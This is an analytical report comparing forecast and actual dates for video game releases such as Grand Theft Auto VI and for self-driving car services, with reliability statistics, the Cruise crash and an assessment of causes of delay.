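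### Grand Theft Auto VI and other famous delays

*Grand Theft Auto VI* has an unusually complete set of public dates. Its developer, Rockstar Games, first announced the game in February 2022 (Fortune, 2025) and gave 2025 as the first release window in December 2023 (Rockstar Games, 2023). The parent company, Take-Two Interactive, later narrowed this to fall 2025 (PCGamesInsider, *Take-Two revenue flat year-on-year, firm names GTA 6 release window*). On 2 May 2025, it delayed the game to 26 May 2026 (Take-Two Interactive, 2025), and on 6 November 2025 it delayed it again, to 19 November 2026 (Take-Two Interactive, 2025). The game came out that day, and ABC News' *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ sets record with $3.79B in first-day retail sales* (2026) gives Rockstar's own estimate of its earnings.

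| Forecast made | Predicted release | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | by the end of 2025 | 25 months | 35.5 months | 1.4 |
| 2 May 2025 | 26 May 2026 | 12.8 months | 18.6 months | 1.5 |
| 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2026 | 12.4 months | 12.4 months | 1.0 |

The first ratio is generous to Rockstar because it counts to the last day of 2025, and counting to the middle of that year gives 1.9. Either way, the game was about as late as a fairly late business IT project. The last forecast was exactly right, which is more impressive than it is for most final revisions because Rockstar made it more than a year ahead.

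Some games run much later. In April 1997, 3D Realms announced *Duke Nukem Forever* for release the following year, but it came out in June 2011, under another developer. Even if the planned release date is taken as the end of 1998, the lateness ratio is above 8.

*Squadron 42*, a single-player spin-off of the crowdfunded space game *Star Citizen*, may end up nearly as late. PC Gamer's *You're going to hear a lot of release dates this summer* gives its original release year as 2014, while PC Gamer's *Star Citizen's Squadron 42 delayed again* gives 2015. In August 2026 its director, Chris Roberts, moved the release from the end of that year to the second quarter of 2027. Even if the game meets its new date, the ratio, counted from the crowdfunding campaign in late 2012, will be about 7 if the original year was 2014, or about 5 if it was 2015.

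The developer of *Cyberpunk 2077* postponed it several times, then released it in such poor condition that Sony removed it from the PlayStation Store. Repairs took years. A lateness ratio based on the release date would leave out that work, much as the payroll system looked less late without its tax module. EGM's interviews suggest why companies release unfinished games. Big publishers want to catch the holiday shopping season, and many have a financial year that ends in March. Delaying a game by one week, into April, can take more than a hundred million dollars out of the year's results.

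### Why games run late

Some of the causes also delay other software. Large games depend on many specialised teams, and one team often can't work until another has finished, which developers call blocking. Kotaku Australia (2017) reports that BioWare made *Dragon Age: Inquisition* with an engine (the underlying software that runs a game) created by a studio in Stockholm. Because of the time difference, a developer who got stuck at noon might find that everyone who could help had gone home. Blocking affects sound and visual effects teams most, because they often have to wait until the rest of the game is nearly done, when little time is left to make up for a delay.

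Games also tend to grow during development. BioWare postponed *Inquisition* by about a year to add features, including a large open world, and then by another six weeks to fix bugs.

Crowdfunding can make this worse, because campaigns often promise extra features if they raise more money but keep the same delivery date. WayForward asked for $400,000 to make *Shantae: Half-Genie Hero* and raised $776,000. It had then promised its backers more than it could make on schedule, and the game, due in October 2014, came out in December 2016. The studio remaking *System Shock* raised 50% more than its $900,000 goal, and publishers then asked what it could do with more money. It spent time and money on prototypes to impress them, but they never paid. By early 2018 the project had drifted so far from the original idea that the studio stopped work for several months.

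These cases fit Mollick's finding that delays increase with funding. They also suggest that some of the delay came from developers making a bigger product than they first planned.

Studios also struggle to plan for whether a game will be fun, because a designer may discover that nobody enjoys a fight only after building it. The makers of *Shovel Knight* had this trouble with the bosses in an expansion they had hoped to release in 2015 and finished in March 2017. Blizzard treats its release dates as targets and will delay a game to improve it, as it did with *StarCraft II* and *Diablo III*. Another studio, Fatshark, told EGM that it moves its internal date if it doesn't expect review scores of at least 80 out of 100.

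Rockstar gave quality as its reason for both delays. In May 2025 it said it needed extra time to reach the quality players expected, according to MPR News' *Grand Theft Auto VI delayed again, this time until May 2026* (2025). TechRadar's *Grand Theft Auto 6 delayed again, but it'll still ship in 2026* quotes a similar line about polish from that November. Any company would rather say this than admit it had planned badly. But the first delay is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, since Take-Two's shares fell by nearly 7 percent that day. The game received near-perfect reviews, according to Euronews' *'Grand Theft Auto VI' released after 13-year wait* (2026).

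Across Steam, late games got slightly worse reviews than games released on time. If we picked one late and one on-time game of the same genre at random, the on-time game would have the better rating about 53 or 54 times in a hundred. The extra time may still have helped, because games in trouble are more likely to need a delay and might have been worse without it.

Finally, publishers reschedule games to avoid bigger ones. Roberts said he had postponed *Squadron 42* to avoid *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which would get nearly all the press coverage even though it wasn't coming out on PC that November. According to GamingBolt's *Squadron 42 Pushed Back to Q2 2027*, his studio planned to let early backers play the game in October, which suggests it was at least close to finished. But the studio had already missed its dates by more than a decade, so the rival's launch could also have been a convenient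 excuse.

A game's release can be moved later or earlier to avoid a competitor. The makers of *Stray Gods* delayed it a week to avoid *Baldur's Gate 3*, whose developer had brought it forward to avoid *Starfield*. A finished game may also wait four or five months for translation or for versions on other machines, because publishers like to launch everywhere at once. These delays involve only deployment, so they give no reason to think that the technology took longer to build than its makers expected.

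### Famous games and cancelled games

Lists of notorious delays make games in general seem later than they are. The journalist Jason Schreier chose ten games of varied size and genre for a book about how games are made, and was surprised to find that all ten had been delayed. But a game with an eventful history is more likely to end up in a book, and ten cases are too few to establish a base rate.

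Of the most-backed Kickstarter games that had come out by 2019, 91 percent were late, compared with 77 percent in Cliqist's broader count. Popularity probably explains some of the difference, since popular campaigns raise more money and take on more work.

Leaving out games that never appear has the opposite effect. *A Look at Kickstarted Video Game Delivery Rates* (Un Subject, 2014) followed 366 game projects funded by the end of 2012. By the end of 2013, only 37 percent had delivered everything they promised, and about one in ten had done so on time. Counting only the projects that had delivered more than doubles the on-time share, to roughly a quarter, which is close to Cliqist's 23 percent.

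Most of the unfinished projects were probably late rather than abandoned. Mollick estimated from his survey of backers that about 9 percent of funded Kickstarter projects never deliver, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 percent. Outside crowdfunding, one of the games in Schreier's book, *Star Wars 1313*, was delayed several times before Disney closed the studio and cancelled it. Neither Cliqist's count nor the Steam study would include it.

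Public release dates also don't show delays that happen before the first announcement. Kotaku Australia reports that even games that seem to arrive on time have usually been delayed internally at least once. The main exceptions are series such as *Madden* and *Call of Duty*, which come out every year whether or not the developers want more time.

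## Self-driving cars: the dates predicted and the dates achieved

Self-driving cars have arrived in stages, not on a single day like a video game, and many forecasters never said which stage they meant. Engineers classify driving automation on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching in some conditions but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, as long as the car operates within a set area and under set conditions. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere.

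The lateness ratio depends heavily on the choice of stage. On 25 September 2012, when California's governor visited Google to sign a law on self-driving cars, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand" the years until people could experience the technology, according to Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012). That allows five years at most, so the deadline was September 2017.

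| What counts as arrival | When it happened | Lateness ratio for Brin |
|---|---|---|
| One passenger rides alone on public roads | October 2015 | 0.6 |
| Anyone in one city can hail a driverless car | October 2020 | 1.6 |
| A driverless service runs in ten US metropolitan areas | February 2026 | 2.7 |
| A privately owned car drives itself anywhere | not by December 2026 | above 2.8 |

The 2015 passenger was Steve Mahan, a blind man who rode around Austin alone in Google's car. Waymo, Google's renamed car project, ran the 2020 service in Phoenix. Brin also said that employees would test the cars within a year and that the general public would get them "several years after that". He seems to have had public use in mind, so 1.6 is probably the fairest figure.

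### Carmakers' targets

In August 2013 Nissan promised commercially viable autonomous driving in several models by 2020. The most advanced system it had on sale by then let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways but required them to watch the road. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021. It closed Argo AI, the company developing the software, in October 2022. Neither target has a lateness ratio, because neither company delivered what it had described.

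General Motors came closer. In November 2017 it told investors to expect a robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began giving the public driverless rides in San Francisco in February 2022, about 50 months after the forecast rather than 25, so the ratio is 2.0. But GM had promised a launch at scale, which Cruise never achieved. GM suspended the service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and closed it in December 2024.

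*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), reproduces a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. That is a terrible record, but the 18 misses were far from independent, and each company had reason to worry about looking slower than its rivals.

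Honda did much better with a more modest target. In June 2017 it said it aimed to have Level 3 driving on motorways by 2020. It began leasing a Level 3 car in Japan in March 2021, which gives a ratio of about 1.05. But Honda leased out only 100 cars, and drivers could look away from the road only in slow motorway traffic. Honda also said in 2017 that it aimed to reach Level 4 by 2025, and it missed that target.

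In 2018, Waymo agreed to take up to 20,000 electric Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, orders that people also cite as failed forecasts. By May 2025 it had 1,500 Jaguars on the road and was building another 2,000, according to Brooks, and it had already retired its minivans. Waymo clearly thought a much larger fleet was possible, but "up to 62,000" is a ceiling, and the minivan deal gave no date for reaching it, so we can't compute a ratio from it.

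### Elon Musk's dates for Tesla

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given more dates than anyone else. In December 2015 he told *Fortune* magazine that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls. Tesla made no such trip in 2017. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

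Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to watch for trouble. In January 2026, it began offering the public rides without these monitors, according to *Driverless Robotaxi Service Unlocked Across Austin* (Liu, 2026, title translated from Chinese). If the 2019 forecast had been only for a first driverless service, its ratio would be about 4.0.

Tesla is still far from a million robotaxis. It had more than 1,300 in early December 2026, according to crowdsourced figures quoted in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The ratio for that forecast is therefore at least 4.5 and still rising. Putting a million robotaxis into operation is now one of the goals in Musk's pay package. If complete autonomy meant that customers' own cars would drive themselves, the 2015 forecast has done worse, with a ratio of at least 5.5,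 because the system Tesla sells for those cars still has "Supervised" in its name.

Musk's short-term forecasts have also failed. In 2025 he said that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November he was talking only of doubling the fleet, from a starting size that Brooks puts at 30 cars. Liu reports that in June 2026 Tesla had about 20 cars driving without supervision, all in Austin.

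It is hard to say how much Musk's forecasts reflected honest optimism, because early dates also helped Tesla sell a self-driving package to customers who expected their cars to be able to use it soon. His record is good evidence about his own announcements but weaker evidence about what engineers elsewhere believed.

### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. It opened in Phoenix in 2020 and did not add San Francisco until 2024, according to EVMagz. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta followed, then Miami in January 2026. On 24 February it expanded to ten metropolitan areas by adding Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026).

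Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September. It then counted 14 cities, a figure repeated in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas on the same day. Las Vegas opened two weeks later, bringing Waymo's count to 15. Waymo took more than five years to grow from one city to ten, then added five more in less than seven months. In late October, it expanded its existing services in five areas by a total of nearly 250 square miles (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

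The number of rides has grown less steadily. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The weekly rate was 50 percent higher than a year earlier but only about 8 percent above the weekly peak in April. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles that quarter without a passenger.

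Waymo has mostly kept its recent promises about new American cities. It opened in the two it had promised for 2025, and before the end of February 2026 it had opened in all five it had promised for that year. It also planned to start a commercial service in London in September 2026, but in the middle of that month no operator had permission to sell driverless rides there (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). Three public bodies each had to give approval, and none had done so by late August. An official at one of them, Transport for London, had said in July that she saw no rush to publish the guidelines.

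Tesla is growing quickly from a much smaller base. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running entirely without monitors. In December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. Kothari notes that Tesla's total may include miles driven under supervision. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on 10 December.

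The main Chinese operators are Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025 and a peak of more than 250,000 a week that October. Apollo Go, China's largest service, was roughly comparable to Waymo, which gave over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026.

### Christiano's bets

Most of these dates came from companies with something to sell, but Paul Christiano (2023), an AI alignment researcher, bet his own money on his forecast. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that the public would be able to take self-driving rides in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60 percent in April 2016, between 50 and 60 percent by the middle of 2017, and under 50 percent by 2018.

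He lost the bets. When they came due, he thought only Phoenix clearly met the conditions. Readers of his post pointed out that Cruise was also operating in several cities, but it had a waiting list, and in San Francisco many customers could use it only at night and in half the city.

A reader asked whether he would bet at even odds on July 2028 instead. He said yes, and gave a median estimate of about two and a half years, or around January 2026, for a service that anyone could hail in 10 of the 50 largest US cities.

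When Waymo met these conditions depends on whether a city counts while the company is still choosing its riders. On 24 February 2026 it had services in ten metropolitan areas, but Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) explains that it was inviting people in the four new ones from a list. (Orlando is not one of the 50 largest cities by population. San Jose is, and Waymo's Bay Area service already reached it, so the total is still ten.)

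Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas on 4 August (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026) and in Houston on 20 August (another post in the same series). San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa followed on 14 October, Waymo announced. With Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, that makes ten cities. Riders in Austin and Atlanta book through Uber and aren't guaranteed a driverless car, so a very strict judge might exclude those two.

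| Christiano's forecast | Ten cities, some by invitation (February 2026) | Ten cities open to anyone (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016: 60% by July 2023 | 1.36 | 1.45 |
| July 2023: median of January 2026 | 1.03 | 1.3 |

The first row slightly understates how late the service was, because someone who gives an event a 60 percent chance by July 2023 has a median date somewhat before then. Even so, Christiano's first forecast, made more than seven years ahead with only 10 to 20 hours of research, was too early by about as much as an ordinary IT project's schedule.

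His second forecast was very close on the looser reading. It was also easier to make, since Waymo was already running in Phoenix and testing elsewhere. He had some luck too, because a minute after posting his answer he changed it from 2 years to 2.5, and the original number would have given a ratio of 1.3. He also gave a median of 3.5 years for a stricter test, which required the service in each city to cover more than half of all commutes. That forecast can't be scored yet because it runs to January 2027.

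Christiano lost a dozen bets, but they all depended on the same event, so they count as a single miss. An event with a 60 percent chance fails to happen four times in ten. Christiano thinks that, on the evidence available in 2016, he should have said 30 to 40 percent, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. He reasons that the timing could easily have been different. The pandemic, for example, seems to have set ride-hailing back considerably.

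### Was everyone too optimistic?

Christiano's experience contradicts the common claim that everyone in the 2010s expected self-driving cars within a few years. Almost everyone he talked to thought a 50 percent chance was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He attributes the impression of wild optimism to vague headlines, Musk, and the high valuations of self-driving companies. A high valuation doesn't require much confidence, because an investor can reasonably back a company with a one in five chance of success if the payoff is large enough.

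This is useful testimony but not very strong evidence. Three people are a small sample, and Christiano was describing conversations from up to seven years earlier. He was also looking for people to bet against, so he would have heard more from those who disagreed with him.

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various tasks, and the typical answer for driving a truck was 2027. This suggests that a typical AI researcher expected driving to take about another decade, at a time when Ford was promising a car without a steering wheel in five years. The survey gives Christiano's claim some support but doesn't test it directly, because the question was about trucks rather than taxis, and about ability rather than a service in ten cities.

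The executives in Brooks's chart and the sceptics Christiano met may both have been typical of their groups. The executives were announcing dates to investors and customers, while Christiano's acquaintances were giving odds in conversation.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) says he was reacting to hype, including fears that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. Most of his predictions about self-driving cars are that something will happen no earlier than a given year.

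| Prediction for the United States | No earlier than | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive themselves | 2025 | Waymo reached 10 areas in February 2026, with cars used only as taxis |
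| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities by its own count |
| Driverless taxis in one major city that pick up and drop off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo had a service much like this in San Francisco by 2024 |

Brooks's predicted date for ten cities looks very accurate, especially compared with what carmakers were promising at the time. In January 2026, he judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall.

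His prediction in the last row, though, appears far too pessimistic. He admits that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he expected in 2032 at the earliest, which would make it eight years early. He doesn't count this as a miss, because Waymo's cars can ask people in a control centre for help, which he thinks means they aren't driverless. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. The Phoenix service opened before his date too, by less than three months, so he can call that prediction correct only by ruling out remote help or by saying that the Phoenix suburbs aren't a major city.

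One reader accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" in a Hacker News thread, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, posted by calvinfo. The reader cited the reports Waymo must file in California, which show that its cars drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. A disengagement is when a person, usually a test driver in the car, takes over from the software, but Brooks was objecting to the remote advice that a car requests.

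Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides, or roughly once every 200 miles. Brooks had written that people believed this happened every few miles. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, since a car might request help without stopping, but the help appears much rarer than he supposed.

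Whether even occasional help disqualifies the service depends partly on the definition. SAE's standard distinguishes advising a car from driving it remotely, and allows advice in a driverless vehicle. The difference hardly matters to passengers, but it matters more to the business, because a company that needs many remote staff saves less by removing the driver. Brooks has a point that cheap taxis were a large part of what the industry promised. But his 2018 prediction was about whether passengers could get a driverless ride from one arbitrary place to another, and in San Francisco they more or less can.

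The form of Brooks's predictions also helps him. "No earlier than 2032" is wrong only if the technology arrives before 2032, and it stays correct even if the technology never arrives, so someone who gave very late dates for everything would score almost perfectly. The carmakers' promises could fail only in the opposite way, if the technology arrived later than promised. To compare Brooks with Christiano, we would need the dates by which Brooks thought each event was as likely as not to have happened, and he rarely gave any.

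His prediction about 50 cities is still open. In January 2026 he expected Waymo to reach ten cities that year and thought it unlikely that the number would then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo passed ten in February, but his prediction will prove too pessimistic only if Waymo and its competitors are in 50 of the 100 biggest cities by the end of 2027.

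## Why self-driving took so long after the first good demonstrations

Engineers could make a car drive itself long before anyone could sell rides in one. In October 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two years later six finished DARPA's Urban Challenge, where they had to obey traffic rules among other cars on a disused air base. Dmitri Dolgov told the venture capital firm a16z that about a dozen veterans of these contests, including him, started Google's self-driving project in 2009.

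The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars in about 2014. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called it a perfect drive and said he had thought the technology was very close. Google's project, which became Waymo, didn't open a driverless service to the public until 2020 and didn't reach ten cities until 2026.

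### What a perfect ride leaves out

Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every thousand miles on average. The chance of a 20-mile ride without one is 0.999²⁰, or 98 percent. For a car that makes one serious mistake every million miles, the chance is 99.998 percent. A passenger couldn't tell the two cars apart from one such ride. But if a fleet drove a million miles a week, it would average a thousand serious mistakes a week with the first kind of car and one with the second.

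Google's cars were probably closer to the first kind when Karpathy took his ride. In its report to California for the 14 months to November 2015, Google said test drivers had to take over 341 times, about once every 1,200 miles. Most of these incidents would not have ended in a crash, but human drivers set a very high standard. According to figures used in *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's study for the research organisation RAND, American drivers have one reported crash about every 530,000 miles, one reported injury every 1.3 million miles and one death every 92 million miles.

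Karpathy describes the work between a demonstration and a product as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 percent of the time has two. He argues that each additional nine takes about as much work as the last. Measured per mile, a car that fails once in a thousand miles has three nines, and one that fails once in a million has six. By his rule, the developers of the first car have done only half the work needed to reach the second car's reliability, even though their car already gives nearly perfect rides.

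Karpathy guessed that his team at Tesla added two or three nines of reliability in five years, or roughly one every two years. At that pace, a car with three nines in 2014 would have had six around 2020, when Waymo opened its service in Phoenix. The match is partly luck, since the pace comes from a different company and Karpathy wasn't sure of his count.

His rule may also understate how hard the later nines are. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. At one failure per thousand miles, that distance would give engineers about 1,300 failures to study, but at one per million it would give them about one. To keep finding the same number of failures, a developer needs ten times as much driving for each additional nine, on the road or in simulation.

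### How many miles prove a car safe

A developer also has to show that the car is reliable enough. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than human drivers'.

Let R be the probability that a car gets through one mile without a death. The probability that it gets through n miles is Rⁿ. To have confidence C in the result, we need n to be large enough that a car which only just matched human drivers would have a chance of at most 1 − C of such a clean record. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving gives

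n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Human drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. (For rare failures, the distance needed at 95 percent confidence is always close to 3 divided by the failure rate per mile.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and Google had 55 cars at the time.

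That is the best case. With a single death along the way, the same reasoning requires about 435 million miles. Proving that the cars are better than human drivers takes far longer if the difference is small:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
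| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80 percent chance that the test detects the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. They recommended simulations, pilot services and rules that could change as evidence came in.

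The required mileage falls quickly if the cars are much safer than people. By a similar calculation, a car with an 80 percent lower fatality rate would have a more than 80 percent chance of passing the test within 600 million miles.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of RAND's 275 million. That mileage doesn't show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. RAND's figure applies only if no deaths occur, and Waymo's published counts combine fatal crashes with serious-injury ones. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. RAND also used a human death rate that covers every kind of road and vehicle, while Waymo compares itself with human drivers on city streets.

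The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Waymo publishes the data so that others can check it.

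The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, though only 35 percent fewer of the latter in San Francisco. The researchers had to judge which minor bumps a human driver would have reported, and they relied on mileage that Waymo had volunteered. They couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because none had disclosed its driverless miles.

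Waymo's comparison excludes motorways and involves little or no snow, and both studies count drunk and distracted people among the human drivers. But the reductions in injuries are too large for these differences to explain easily.

Almost all of this evidence came after the launch. Waymo (2023) reported on its first million driverless miles more than two years after the service opened to the public in Phoenix. By the launch, Waymo had driven tens of millions of miles with a person at the wheel, but its driverless miles were less than 1/275 of RAND's minimum. So the lack of statistical proof can't have prevented a first service. It better explains why Waymo then expanded slowly, since a small service limits the harm while the evidence accumulates.

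### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of one of Cruise's driverless cars. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two reports Cruise commissioned.

Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its software had predicted paths for her and the other car that could cross. But the software did not account for a possible collision between them, and the Cruise car kept accelerating. It could still have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. The software sent the command to brake about half a second after she entered the lane, and the car hit her at nearly 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped.

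The software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car was supposed to pull over after a side impact. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her about 20 feet. It stopped only because her body was making a wheel slip. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

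Cruise employees told investigators that it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian in such a crash, which they called an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a safe car has to respond reasonably to the vast majority of dangers that other people create. He has the better argument, because a fleet that drives millions of miles will meet many different freak accidents, even though any particular one is rare. Even according to one of the commissioned reports, an attentive human driver would have known something had been hit and would not have driven on without checking.

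Cruise made things worse by failing to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), issued on 24 October, stopped the commercial service on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped.

A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and found no intentional deception (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving federal investigators a false record with intent to influence them, and agreed to a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

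Uber's self-driving programme also never recovered after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber sold the unit in 2020. A good average safety record may not protect a company from the effects of a single crash. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that public acceptance also depends on whether a car drives negligently or behaves in ways that damage trust.

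### Technical, economic and regulatory causes

No one has measured how many years each cause added, and the causes affect one another. At Cruise, for example, a technical failure led to a suspension, which probably made the business harder to justify. But comparing places and dates gives some idea of which causes mattered more.

The best evidence that technical problems delayed the first services comes from states with few rules. By 2018 Arizona let companies run driverless cars with little more than a written statement that they met the legal requirements. Waymo still did not open its driverless service to the public there until October 2020. Texas required no state permit when Tesla started in Austin in June 2025, yet Tesla kept an employee in each car for months. Both companies had plenty of money and strong reasons to launch earlier.

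It is less clear which technical problems took the most time. Patel suggested in the interview that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which today's general AI models already have to some degree, so a new self-driving project could go faster than Waymo's did. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this ability developers can now get from existing models, and neither offered data.

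Mapping probably caused less of the delay in the long run. Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that have been mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), which adds work in each new place. But Waymo added cities quickly in 2026, so mapping can't be very slow, though more money and staff must have helped.

Remote assistance has probably let self-driving services launch sooner. Waymo's cars in California stop for help about once every 200 miles, by Hubbard's count, while Waymo has an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. When a car can't work out how to get past roadworks, it can wait for advice, so Waymo could launch without solving every such case. It needed far higher reliability in dangers that leave no time to ask for help. Karpathy suspects people underestimate the role of remote workers, but he said he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo.

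Economic causes have more to do with how quickly services spread. The equipment was expensive at first. In January 2017 Waymo's chief executive said that a top-range lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had cost about $75,000 a few years earlier, and that Waymo had cut this by about 90 percent. If so, the largest saving on lidar came well before the first public service, so its price probably did not delay that service.

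Paying for a whole fleet was harder. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM (2024) said it would stop funding the robotaxis because of the time and resources needed to expand and growing competition, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Companies tend to choose flattering reasons for closing a business, and the announcement didn't mention the crash. But the suspension order allowed Cruise to return once it had fixed the problems, so the regulator alone didn't end the service. Karpathy likewise thinks Waymo had so few cars in 2025 because they weren't yet economical.

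Regulators caused some delay in some places. In California a company needed permission from one agency to run without a driver and from another to charge for rides. Koopman describes contentious public hearings, after cars had blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. A week after Cruise won its last approval, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to scale back. In London, Waymo's planned launch date passed while the company was still waiting for permission. These delays came after the first service in Phoenix, so they can't explain why that service took so long.

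The pandemic accounts for perhaps a year of the delay at most. Waymo stopped its Phoenix service in March 2020 and reopened it that October, and Ford moved its planned launch from 2021 to 2022. Tesla had missed its 2017 date for a coast-to-coast drive, and GM its 2019 date for a robotaxi service, before the pandemic.

### Which causes are peculiar to driving

Driving is unusual in combining three difficulties: a mistake can kill someone, the car often has less than a second to act, and nobody can check the action before it takes effect. Errors in medicine and aviation can also be fatal, and Karpathy pointed out that a mistake in production software can expose the personal data of millions of people. But doctors and programmers can often get a second opinion before acting.

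Checking a system's output can make up for a lot of unreliability. Suppose a system gets 10 percent of its answers wrong, and a reviewer catches 99 percent of the errors. Only one answer in a thousand is then wrong and undetected, so the reviewer has added two nines without improving the system. Review helps less if the reviewer tends to miss the same errors that the system makes, or if checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. Correcting mistakes afterwards also helps. The payroll system described earlier could underpay one employee in a thousand and still be useful, because a clerk could make up the difference the following month.

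A car also has to process sensor data almost instantly, which Patel thinks restricts it to fairly small AI models. A system that drafts a contract can take several minutes and run on much larger computers.

Cost is a difficulty for physical products in general. Each extra robotaxi requires another car, and somebody has to clean, charge and repair it. A company can run another copy of a program for much less, and Karpathy agreed with Patel that software should therefore spread much faster.

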